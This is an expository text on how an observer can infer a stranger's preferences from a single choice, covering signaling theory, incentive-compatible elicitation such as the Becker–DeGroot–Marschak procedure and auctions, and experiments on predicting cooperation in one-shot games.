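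In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon describes two ways leaders can make a threat costly. They can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops, or tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In his models, leaders who use either method never bluff in equilibrium. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledges that, puzzlingly, the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

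A binding commitment can make a stranger predictable without revealing her values. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose she signs an enforceable contract to pay a fine of 3 coins if she defects. If the observer cooperates, she now earns 2 coins by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she loses 2 coins by defecting and earns 0 by cooperating. A stranger who cares only about coins will therefore cooperate, and she will sign if signing persuades the observer to cooperate too. The observer can safely cooperate with anyone who signs, but he learns nothing about how generous she is, because a generous stranger would also sign. The contract also needs a court or an audience, which two people who meet once may not have.

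Quek tested how people judge the credibility of different signals and found that sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible only when the cost was high. Costs that the sender pays in advance but can recover by following through, like a deposit, improved credibility even when they were low. These experiments measured whether people found the signals convincing and did not test whether those people were right.

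But words are sometimes useful in bargaining. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) says only that threats without direct costs sometimes cannot change perceptions in highly adversarial settings. Fearon cites work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which costless talk credibly shows that someone is willing to negotiate seriously.

### Leaving one of each

Acts that aren't meant as signals can also reveal something about a stranger's values. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied how people interpret small acts of consideration, such as which snacks someone leaves for a colleague. In their model, a person A chooses what to take by weighing her own enjoyment against that of B, who gets whatever is left:

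U = w_A·R_A + w_B·R_B,

where R_A and R_B are the two people's enjoyment and w_A and w_B are the weights that A gives them. If A doesn't know B's tastes, she uses her expectation of R_B.

A takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, leaving the rest for B. Suppose each person values a favourite treat at 2 and the other kind at 1.5, and a second treat of the same kind gives 80% as much enjoyment as the first. A prefers brownies, so two brownies are worth 3.6 to her and one of each is worth 3.5. If she has no idea which kind B prefers, leaving him two cupcakes is worth 3.15 to him on average, and leaving one of each is worth 3.5. If she takes one of each, she gives up 0.1 so that he can expect 0.35 more. Unless she has made a mistake, she must care about his enjoyment at least two-sevenths as much as her own.

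If she knows that B prefers cupcakes, taking both brownies is best for both of them. Taking one of each would then leave each of them 0.1 worse off, so it would no longer be considerate.

The participants reasoned in much the same way. When A didn't know B's tastes, they thought she cared about B if she left one of each. When she knew that B preferred cupcakes, they thought she cared about him if she took both brownies and didn't care about him if she took one of each. In a version where A didn't know which co-worker would come next, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with participants' average ratings. The correlation was 0.41 for a rule that counted only how much A gave up, and 0.35 for one that counted only how much the next person received.

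To judge from such a choice how much A cares about B, an observer must know what A believed about B, so the problem of separating values from beliefs remains. In another experiment, Davis and colleagues told participants how much A cared about B and asked what A knew. When a considerate A took both burgers and left two veggie wraps, participants inferred that A thought B preferred wraps.

The brownie is also an easy signal to fake, because a selfish person would willingly give up 0.1 to impress the observer. Davis and colleagues contrast a subway rider who offers her seat to a pregnant passenger, perhaps for show, with one who just leaves the seat free. Their experiments left out concern for reputation and measured how people judge such acts, not whether those judgments are correct.

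### People who dislike lying

The analysis of the promise to cooperate assumed that lying has no downside for the liar. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, points out that a liar may be caught in an audit or have to spend effort falsifying evidence, and that some people dislike lying. Two strangers who will never meet again can't usually count on audits, so this dislike matters most. As evidence of it, Kartik cites experiments by Uri Gneezy, by Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz, and by Sjaak Hurkens and himself, in which people seemed averse to lying even though their messages had no other downside for them. He also cites an experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang in which people revealed more than the theory of cheap talk predicts.

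In Kartik's model, the speaker wants to seem better than she is, and a bigger lie carries a larger penalty. Almost everyone exaggerates, but people at the lower end exaggerate by different amounts, so the listener can work out the truth from what they claim. People at the upper end all make the highest claims, so the listener can't tell them apart. Because the listener expects exaggeration and allows for it, a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than she is.

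Some people may mind leaving a false impression more than saying something false. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who gains one unit for each unit she adds to the receiver's estimate P, but loses (e/2)(P − x)², where x is her own honest estimate and e measures how much she minds deceiving him. She does best when P = x + 1/e, so she behaves like a sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a bias of 1/e. If x were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as in the firewood example, her message could convey which of two intervals x falls in when e = 10, but would convey nothing when e is 4 or less. So even someone who always wants to look better can convey something if she minds deceiving people enough.

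Language models provide another test, because researchers can set their bias exactly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of the sender, with a known bias and a true value to report. At b = 0.12, where the theory allows two intervals, the messages conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as in the most informative equilibrium, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver could recover the truth by subtracting. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. At least some could play strategically, since they often named the correct interval once the researchers told them how many there should be. The receiver could decode these messages because he had many to learn from, an advantage that someone hearing one claim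 from a stranger lacks.

For that person, a dislike of lying turns a promise into weak evidence. In the loan example at the start, one stranger in four is a sharer, lending to a sharer earns 30 coins, and lending to a keeper loses 20. Suppose sharers always repay, keepers never do, and the observer asks the stranger to promise to repay. All sharers promise, but 30% of keepers would rather go without the loan than lie. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so a promise raises the probability that she is a sharer from 25% to 32%. Lending breaks even at 40%, so he still shouldn't lend. The promise would change his decision only if more than half of keepers refused to lie.

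A refusal to promise is much stronger evidence. In this example only keepers refuse, so he can be certain that a stranger who won't promise is a keeper. In practice, a few sharers might refuse because they found the question insulting or doubted they could repay.

The strength of a promise as evidence also depends on what the speaker would gain by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 5 coins if the observer believes her promise to cooperate and 1 if he doesn't. If lying bothers her as much as losing 6 coins, she won't lie to gain 4, but she will if the payoffs are ten times as large and she would gain 40. Unless people's dislike of lying grows with the stakes, a promise becomes weaker evidence as the observer has more to lose by believing it, and a stranger's claim that something enormous is at stake gives him very little reason to believe that it is.

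## Choices designed to reveal a value at one attempt

The stranger who agreed to pay $30 for the acid-rain plan could only say yes or no, so her answer could show only whether she valued the plan at $30 or more. If the observer asks for the highest price she would pay, she can name any number, but she has no incentive to be accurate, and she has a reason to name a low number if he might charge it. Economists have designed procedures that allow many answers and make the true one the most profitable. On this view, how much a single act reveals depends on the question the observer asks.

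### Naming a price before seeing it

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) write in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* that a person's utility function is "almost impossible to measure directly". The procedure named after them measures one value at a time by ensuring that the price a person names does not set the price she pays.

Suppose the observer has a jar of honey to sell. The stranger states the most she would pay, and then a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than her stated maximum, she buys the honey at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

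Call her true value v, the number she states s and the price p. She gains v − p if she buys and nothing if she doesn't, so she wants to buy whenever p is below v. Stating v makes her buy in exactly those cases. If she states more than v, the only change is that she also buys when p is between v and s, paying more than the honey is worth to her. If she states less than v, the only change is that she misses purchases she would have liked when p is between s and v. Stating v is therefore at least as good as any other answer, whatever the price. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. She doesn't need to guess which prices are likely, so the observer doesn't need to know what she believes about them.

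Suppose the honey is worth 7 coins to her and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Her expected gain from stating s is

(7s − s²/2) / 10,

which is 2.45 coins at s = 7 and 2.25 at both s = 9 and s = 5. Overstating or understating by 2 therefore costs her 0.2 coins on average. In general, the cost of a misstatement is (s − v)²/20, so an error of 1 costs only 0.05.

### Bids against other people

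In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961) proposed this rule for sales and contracts in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The proof is the same as before, with the highest rival bid in place of the random price. A bidder's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding her value.

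Vickrey compares the sealed-bid rule with an ordinary auction, where bidding stops at roughly the second-highest value. An observer of the ordinary auction learns only that the winner values the object at least that much, whereas in the sealed version the winner has written down her own value. But a losing bid can set the price someone else pays, so a stranger who dislikes the other bidder may bid more than the object is worth to her. A random price removes this motive because there is no other bidder.

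In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who bid her full value would gain nothing by winning. She bids less, and the observer has to work out how much less. Vickrey solved a simple case in which N bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and care only about expected money. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N times her value, or half her value when there are two bidders.

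Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed how to work back from bids to values without assuming that values follow any particular distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids below b, and g(b) the density of rival bids at b, roughly how many rivals bid close to b. A bidder facing n − 1 rivals wins with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so her expected gain is (v − b)·G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. At her best bid, a slightly higher one would bring no further gain, which means that

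(v − b)(n − 1)g(b) = G(b).

Rearranging gives the formula for her value:

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b)).

Everything on the right side of the formula is observable. With two bidders and Vickrey's evenly spread values, bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula becomes v = 2b, so a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. With five bidders, competition would push bids closer to values, and the same bid would imply a value of only 0.375.

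The observer needs just one bid from the stranger, but many from other people to estimate G and g. He uses these other bids to estimate the competition she faced, not as a prior on what she likes. In *Empirical Implementation of Nonparametric First-Price Auction Models*, Henderson, List and colleagues (2011) describe how the analyst pools bids from auctions with the same number of bidders, estimates G from the share of bids below each amount and g from a smoothed version of the data, and puts each bid into the formula. The estimates are poor near the lowest and highest bids, and Guerre and colleagues leave out bids close to either end. The method therefore handles unusually high bids badly, though they might seem the most revealing.

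The calculation also assumes equilibrium. In the model as Henderson and colleagues describe it, each bidder knows her own value, draws it independently of the others, knows the distribution their values come from, and bids to maximise her expected gain. If a stranger misjudges her rivals, the calculation gives the wrong value. Suppose she thinks the chance of her rival bidding below b is (2b)² instead of 2b, so she expects a bid of 0.3 to win 36% of the time instead of 60%. She would then bid two-thirds of her value, and a bid of 0.3 would mean the object is worth 0.45 to her.

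Dislike of risk has a similar effect, because a higher bid makes winning more likely but reduces the gain. Cox, Smith and Walker give the formula v = (N − 1 + r)b/(N − 1) for bids that aren't too high, where r is 1 for a bidder who is indifferent to risk and smaller for one who dislikes it. With two bidders and r = 0.5, a bid of 0.3 again implies 0.45. Econometricians have since found ways to estimate attitudes to risk too, for instance by comparing first-price auctions with ascending ones, but a single bid isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

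### Many choices in one meeting

An observer can also ask for many choices at once and carry out one of them at random. In a price list, the stranger sees ten rows with prices from 1 to 10 coins and marks in each whether she would buy the honey at that price. She can't know which row will be drawn, so she should answer each as if it were the only one. If she says yes up to 7 and no from 8, the honey is worth between 7 and 8 coins to her. If all the rows were carried out, she might end up with seven jars, and the seventh would be worth less to her than the first.

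The price list is a coarse version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, but some people may find it easier to follow. It also exposes some errors that an observer could not detect from a single answer. For example, a stranger who says yes at 3, no at 4 and yes at 5 has slipped or misunderstood.

The strategy method does the same for games. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967 that players should state what they would do in every situation that might arise, before they learn which one has. In a prisoner's dilemma in which the observer moves first, the stranger says how she will respond if he cooperates and how she will respond if he defects. His move then determines which answer takes effect. With the coin payoffs from earlier, her answers have these meanings if she makes no mistakes:

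| If he cooperates | If he defects | What she likes at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 coins each as 5 for her alone, and 1 each as 5 for him alone |
| Defect | Defect | 5 coins for her alone as 3 each, and 1 each as 5 for him alone |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 coins each as 5 for her alone, and 5 for him alone as 1 each |

Under the strategy method, the stranger commits to an answer for each move the observer could make. This separates a distrustful stranger who likes mutual cooperation best from a selfish one, because neither has to guess his move. Binmore needs these answers to assign payoffs. The stranger must give them before the observer moves and without his seeing them. If he could read them first, a stranger who cared only about her own coins would give the answers in the first row to persuade him to cooperate.

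### Choosing one question

Often the observer can ask only one simple question. Suppose he knows from other people that the honey is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 coins to the stranger, and he can make her one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If he asks 5 coins, either answer narrows the range to 5 coins. If he asks 9, she refuses nine times in ten, and he learns only that her value is below 9. The remaining range then averages 8.2 coins.

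A more general measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities pᵢ is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The most informative question is the one whose answer reduces entropy most on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. A question with one very revealing answer is often not the most informative. Suppose half of strangers are sharers and half are keepers. In one test, sharers give half their coins 80% of the time and keepers do so 20% of the time. In another, the stranger can give away everything she owns, which 2% of sharers would do and no keeper would. Doing so would prove she is a sharer, but 99% of strangers wouldn't do it. The first test reduces entropy by about 0.28 bits on average and the second by about 0.01.

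In *An Adaptive Method of Eliciting Time and Risk Parameters*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues use this idea to measure how people weigh risks and delays. Their method asks people to choose between gambles or delayed payments. It picks each question to gain as much information as possible, based on the person's earlier answers and the spread of attitudes in the population, and allows for errors. An observer with time for only one question could ask only the first, which depends entirely on what he knows about other people.

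People seem to have some sense of which choices would be informative. Hurwitz and Schachner, in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, told participants that a stranger had chosen one object from each of two sets, and asked which of the two hidden choices would teach them more about the stranger. Participants preferred to see the choice from the larger set, and favoured sets of objects that differed in style over sets that differed only in colour. In a second experiment, they preferred sets in which every object worked to sets in which some didn't. This makes sense because choosing the only pen that writes is no evidence of taste. The experiments show that people can pick the more informative of two choices, but participants did not have to devise an informative choice themselves, which is harder.

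### When the stranger misunderstands the procedure

The proof that people do best by answering honestly is useful only if the stranger does so. To test this, researchers need an object whose value they already know. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) used the selling version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, asking people to state the lowest price at which they would sell an object worth $2. Only 16.7% said $2. Cason and Plott conclude that some participants had misunderstood the rules, and that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences. In a replication, *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, only 7.9% answered correctly.

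In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) asked whether people's wrong answers under this method are still informative. He gave 150 people in a German laboratory a virtual object that they could keep for a fixed payment or sell at a random price between 0 and 100 units. The payment was 60 units for half of them and 30 for the rest.

| | Object worth 60 | Object worth 30 |
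|---|---|---|
| Average price stated | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| Standard deviation | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Share who stated a best price (the value or one unit more) | 13.3% | 5.3% |

People asked too much on average, but they asked more for the more valuable object. Späth concludes that the method can compare the values of different goods even when it can't measure the value of a single good.

This seriously limits what an observer can learn from a single answer. If the stated prices in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a stated price of 65 is about equally likely whether the object is worth 30 or 60, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. A stated price of 80 is about 3.4 times as likely if the object is worth 60 as if it is worth 30. The observer therefore needs to weigh a stranger's stated price like any other evidence, using a likelihood ratio based on how people actually answer.

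Sellers may mistakenly think they will receive the price they name instead of the random one, which would explain part of the pattern. Under that belief, the best price is 80 for an object worth 60 and 65 for one worth 30. The most common answer was 80 when the object was worth 60, but 50 or 60 when it was worth 30.

The penalty for a wrong answer was also tiny. A unit was worth one euro cent, so a seller who stated the average price lost about 1 cent in the first group and 3 cents in the second. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they won't help someone who wrongly believes she understands the rules. Späth's instructions were short and had no examples, and participants who spent longer reading them were more likely to give a best answer. He also cites an experiment in Uganda by Burchardi and colleagues in which about 86% of bids were rational, so confusion doesn't have to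 be widespread. A practice round with an object of known value would show the observer whether the stranger has understood.

Späth cites Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and John Horowitz, who argue that even in theory the method may not reveal a person's true value. The proof assumes that honey bought at 6 coins is equally good whatever other prices were possible. If the stranger would resent paying 6 when she could have paid 1, how much she values the honey depends on the range of possible prices, and stating 7 may no longer be best.

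### Trust and refusal

The stranger must also believe that the number she states won't affect the price. In 1797 Goethe offered a publisher his new poem, *Hermann and Dorothea*, on terms much like these. He left a sealed minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to make an offer. If the offer was at least that much, the publisher would pay only the minimum. But the lawyer told the publisher what the minimum was, so the publisher didn't need to reveal how much more he would have paid.

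A stranger buying honey has the opposite worry, that the seller will raise the price once he hears her number. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that he will charge her the full amount she stated whenever the drawn price is lower. With a value of 7 and prices spread evenly from 0 to 10, her best answer is then

s = 7/(1 + q).

If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the observer will cheat her, she says 5.6. She would say the same if she trusted him completely and valued the honey at 5.6, so her answer depends on how much she trusts him, even though the procedure was meant to make her beliefs irrelevant. The observer can reassure her by sealing the price in an envelope before she answers and letting her open it afterwards. She doesn't need to know how he chose the price, because honesty is best for any price she can't affect.

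Her answer may also serve some purpose outside the sale, in which case the procedure no longer ensures that honesty is her best choice. If she thinks the observer will be kinder to someone who badly wants honey, she can claim a value of 9 at an average cost of only 0.2 coins. This is a particular problem for anyone who plans to use her answer to decide how to treat her.

She can also refuse to take part. With prices from 0 to 10, someone who values the honey at v coins gains v²/20 coins on average by taking part. That is 2.45 coins if v is 7 and 0.2 if v is 2. If she dislikes listening to the rules as much as losing half a coin, she will take part only if the honey is worth more than about 3.2 coins to her. Refusal would then be evidence of a low value, but she could just as well have refused because she was in a hurry or suspected a trick.

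### What the number measures

A correct answer gives the observer the stranger's willingness to pay, in coins, for one object on one occasion. A rich person and a poor one may both say 7, though the poor one would be giving up far more. As with the acid-rain plan, the answer also depends on what the stranger believes she is buying.

Her price may also depend on whether she starts out owning the object. People tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Cason and Plott's findings raised the possibility that confusion about the procedure causes it. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this with a price list and still found the effect among people who priced an object of known value correctly and could calculate their payoffs. So even if she understands the rules, the observer may infer a different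 value when he asks her to sell than when he asks her to buy.

To measure utility instead of willingness to pay, the observer can replace prices with chances. He describes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to the traveller from the holiday example, and asks for the lowest chance of Cardiff she would accept in place of Bangkok. He then draws a chance at random. If it is at least as high as her answer, she gets the lottery with that chance of Cardiff. Otherwise, she goes to Bangkok. By the same proof as before, her best answer is 3/4 if that chance makes her indifferent. If she judges lotteries by their expected utility, this one answer completes her cardinal utility function for the three cities. For ten cities, the observer would need eight such answers and would also have to know which city she liked best and which least.

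## How well people predict strangers, and whether the inferred preference lasts

People usually decide whether to trust a stranger after talking to her for a few minutes or just looking at her. Researchers have tested the accuracy of these judgments by having people predict what a stranger will do in a one-shot game and then checking what she did. Others have studied whether people who make a choice once make it again, because a correct inference about a preference is of little use if the preference is gone the next day.

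### The benchmark for accuracy

The share of predictions that come true means little until we know how many players cooperate. If 70% of them do, an observer who always predicts cooperation is right 70% of the time without looking at anyone. An observer who predicts cooperation for 70% of players, picked at random, does worse:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Researchers usually treat this second figure as chance, because it is how often the same mix of predictions would be right if they were unrelated to the players' decisions. An observer who is right 65% of the time therefore beats chance but makes more mistakes than someone who always gives the same answer.

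### Half an hour of talk

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment in 1993. Groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding, so a player who meant to defect had good reason to seem friendly. The 99 participants made 198 predictions about each other.

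Players cooperated in 73.7% of their decisions. When participants predicted cooperation, they were right 80.7% of the time, and when they predicted defection, they were right 56.8% of the time. Overall, about 76% of predictions were correct, compared with 65% expected by chance and 74% from always predicting cooperation.

The gain over always predicting cooperation is small because participants seldom predicted defection and missed about 60% of the defectors. But their predictions of defection were informative. Of the people they expected to defect, 57% did, compared with 26% of people overall. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.7.

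In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay report three new studies of this kind and reanalyse the earlier ones.

The reanalysis measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an observer predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the odds that he predicts it when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means he can't tell them apart. The reanalysis includes a 2002 experiment by the economist Jeannette Brosig.

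| Study | Participants | Predictions | Talk before the game | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| First new study | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Second new study | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.2 (1.03 to 4.6) |
| Third new study | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |

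When Sparks and colleagues combined these four with the 1993 experiment and a 2012 study by Lawrence Reed, Katharine Zeglen and Karen Schmidt, the pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. They left out players who openly said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. People can therefore predict a stranger's decision better than chance even when she has a reason to mislead them.

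An odds ratio of 2.19 indicates modest predictive ability. Suppose that 70% of players cooperate and an observer predicts cooperation 70% of the time. With this odds ratio, he predicts it for 75% of the cooperators and 58% of the defectors, and he is right 65% of the time. He would be right 70% of the time if he always predicted cooperation, because even the players he expects to defect cooperate 58% of the time. His impressions still carry information, since the players he expects to cooperate do so 75% of the time.

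The six results also differ by more than sampling error would explain, so accuracy probably depends on the circumstances. Sparks and colleagues point out that the one study with no sign of accuracy had the largest groups, in which each person had less chance to observe the others. Group size may therefore matter, but that is a guess from one study, and none of these experiments varied it.

Some of the games also weren't one-shot encounters between strangers. In the first new study, about 12% were between people who already knew each other, and the researchers did not screen for acquaintances in the other two. Acquaintances don't seem to explain the result, though. Brosig's acquainted pairs predicted each other perfectly, but leaving them out lowers her odds ratio only from 2.6 to 2.3. In the third new study, players learned each other's decisions afterwards, which gave them a reason to protect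 their reputations. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio falls to 1.99.

### Small talk

People often meet without knowing that they will soon have to decide whether to trust each other. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, recreated this situation with 105 students in same-sex groups of three. The students talked for ten minutes on camera before learning that they would play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. In each game, a player could keep $3 or transfer it to the other player, in which case the experimenters doubled it. The students then predicted each other's decisions and earned $1 for each correct prediction.

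Players cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66%. Their partners predicted 109 of the 206 decisions correctly, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. If the partners had always predicted cooperation, they would have been right 136 times.

Most of the students seem to have predicted that others would do what they had just done themselves. In 87% of cases, a player's prediction matched their own choice to cooperate with that partner or defect. Manson and colleagues suggest that defectors may have predicted defection to avoid feeling like cheats, or that people assume others are like them, as Bavard and colleagues' observers did when they had no evidence. The students made their own decisions before predicting their partners', which may have strengthened this tendency. In Reed and colleagues' study, participants predicted first and were more accurate.

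Manson and colleagues also showed the videos to people who had not taken part. Seventy viewers who didn't know that a game was coming got 228 of 409 predictions right, compared with 210 expected by chance. The difference was close to statistical significance, but it came entirely from people judging the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted and which may be a coincidence. Another 35 viewers, who knew about the game before they watched, did no better than chance.

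The results most likely differ from those of the earlier experiments because players in those experiments knew about the game while they talked. This gave defectors more reason to deceive, but it also let an observer ask a stranger what she planned to do and watch how she answered. Ten minutes of talk about courses and hometowns may contain no such evidence. The length of the conversation is a less likely explanation, since Brosig's pairs also had only ten minutes.

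An earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues complicates this explanation. Strangers who talked face to face before an unannounced game predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online. DeSteno and colleagues linked selfish play to four gestures: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands, and touching the face. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures in their own videos and found no connection with defection.

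Students who grew up in wealthier areas cooperated more, and players were more likely to cooperate with attractive partners. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, such as callousness and manipulation, were more likely to defect against partners who had often interrupted them. But partners expected higher scorers to be more cooperative, once the researchers allowed for the partners' own decisions. Manson and colleagues think such people may come across as charming, so an observer who trusts his impression of a stranger may be relying on something the stranger is good at controlling.

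### Faces alone

In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) gave each participant 12 Swiss francs and the choice of sending 10 of them to a stranger, whom they saw only in a photograph. The experimenters tripled the money, and the recipient could return anything from 0 to 30 francs. The 31 recipients had already stated how much they would return, so the researchers knew how trustworthy each one was. On average they returned 6.78 francs, less than the 10 francs sent, and nine never returned anything.

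Participants relied on the faces. The researchers used software to make a more and a less trustworthy-looking version of each face, and the odds that a participant sent money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking one. But among the 56 participants who saw unaltered photographs, trust was almost unrelated to how the recipients behaved. The odds of receiving money were only 1.05 times as high (interval 0.89 to 1.23) for a recipient whose behavior was one standard deviation more trustworthy.

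The participants' earnings show what this cost them:

| Strategy over 31 rounds | Average earnings in francs |
|---|---|
| Always send the money | 210 |
| Judge by the photographs | 257 |
| Decide at random | 260 |
| Never send the money | 310 |

Participants would have earned more by ignoring the faces and keeping their money. But to know that, they would have needed to know how little the recipients returned on average, which the photographs did not show.

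In a second study, Jaeger and colleagues paid 266 people to predict how much each recipient would return. Their predictions were unrelated to the true amounts, whether or not the photographs included hair and other features around the face. Some earlier experiments had found accuracy of about 55%, slightly above chance, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that many of these used the same photographs and some deliberately used the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately. The evidence that people can judge trustworthiness from a still photograph is therefore weak, though these studies provide little evidence about judging a face in conversation.

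### Promises on television

*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that contestants on *Golden Balls*, the show whose split-or-steal game Houlihan and colleagues modelled, chose to split about 53% of the time, with stakes averaging over $20,000. This suggests that the small sums usual in laboratory games aren't the only reason players cooperate. When choices are so evenly divided, an observer who always makes the same prediction does little better than chance, so any evidence about the individual becomes more valuable.

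*Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studied a prisoner's dilemma on a television game show, where contestants could talk before they chose. What they said helped predict their choices under some conditions. About 40% of players promised to cooperate without being asked, and these players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the others. If, for example, 75% of those who promised voluntarily and 25% of the rest cooperated, the likelihood ratio for a voluntary promise would be about 3.7.

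When the presenter asked players directly what they would do, their promises did not predict their behaviour. This fits the theory of cheap talk, since someone who plans to defect can hardly say so when asked. An observer who demands a promise may therefore lose evidence, because he can't learn whether the stranger would have offered one unprompted.

People watching such a game seem to know some of this. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven asked participants how likely each player was to cooperate, before and after the players talked. The participants correctly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise. They could also tell truth from lies in answers to the presenter's question, even though promises made in those answers did not predict cooperation. Presumably they noticed how a player answered as well as what she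 said.

The wording of a promise also helps predict whether someone will cooperate. In 2019 Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder analysed what contestants on *Golden Balls* said before they chose. Those who said outright that they would split were more likely to do it than those who said they wanted to split, or would split if the other player did. Someone who has only said what she wants can steal without having told a direct lie. If she dislikes lying, she has a reason to choose the evasive wording, so an observer can learn something when she avoids an outright promise.

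### Predicting an act without knowing the values behind it

Even perfect predictions would leave much of a stranger's utility function unknown. Suppose she values her own coins and gives a weight w to each coin the other player gets. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, if she expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so she defects when w is less than 2/3.

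An observer who correctly predicts that she will defect still can't tell whether w is 0.1 or 0.5, and so can't tell what she would do if the payoffs changed. For example, if the reward for defecting against a cooperator falls from 5 coins to 4, a player with w = 0.5 cooperates and one with w = 0.1 still defects.

A player's decision also depends on what she expects of the other player. As Manson and colleagues note, most people in such games are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they think the other person will. An observer who correctly predicts that one of them will defect may only have noticed that she distrusts her partner.

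An observer can also predict correctly without knowing anything about the individual. If 70% of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right about 70% of the time. This is enough if the observer only wants to decide whether to play with a stranger. If he wants to do her a favour or share something with her, he needs to know what she would give up to get something else, and none of these experiments measured whether people can judge that.

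### How often people repeat a choice

Even if an observer correctly infers which of two things a stranger preferred, the stranger may choose differently next time. This can happen because she chose by mistake on one of the two occasions, because her preference changed, or because the situation did.

In 1994 the economists John Hey and Chris Orme published an experiment in which 80 people chose one gamble from each of 100 pairs and later chose from the same pairs again. The participants reversed about a quarter of their choices, although they had learned nothing about the gambles in between.

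If their preferences stayed the same, this gives a rough error rate. Suppose that each person picks the gamble she likes less with probability e, independently each time. She reverses her choice when she errs on exactly one of the two occasions, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.25,

which gives e ≈ 0.15. The likelihood ratio from a single choice is then 0.85/0.15, or nearly 6. An observer who first thought that the stranger was equally likely to prefer either gamble should be about 85% confident that she prefers the one she took.

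A different account also fits the same figure. People might have no preference between the gambles in half of the pairs and choose at random there, but always choose the gamble they prefer in the other half. They would then reverse half of their choices in the first group and none in the second, which is again a quarter overall. An observer could distinguish the two accounts by offering the same pair many times. After a single choice, he can say only that a similar person would repeat it about three times in four.

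Choices about how to treat other people may be steadier, at least over a few minutes. In Manson and colleagues' study, over 90% of students made the same decision towards both of their partners. Someone who had seen how a student treated one partner could therefore have predicted how she would treat the other far better than the partners did after ten minutes of conversation. But the students made both decisions in the same session under the same rules, so the result doesn't show whether they would do the same a month later.

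### Retest reliability and a single answer

Psychologists measure how well a test captures lasting differences between people by giving it twice and correlating the scores. This retest reliability, r, is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others and 0 if the first score is no guide to the second. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, r is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences. The best estimate of a person's lasting score is then

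average + r × (her score − average).

Suppose the average score on a test of willingness to take risks is 50, and a stranger scores 80. If the test's reliability, r, is 0.9, the best estimate of the stranger's true score is 77. If r is 0.5, the best estimate is 65, because half the variation in people's scores is error, and an unusually high score probably includes some luck.

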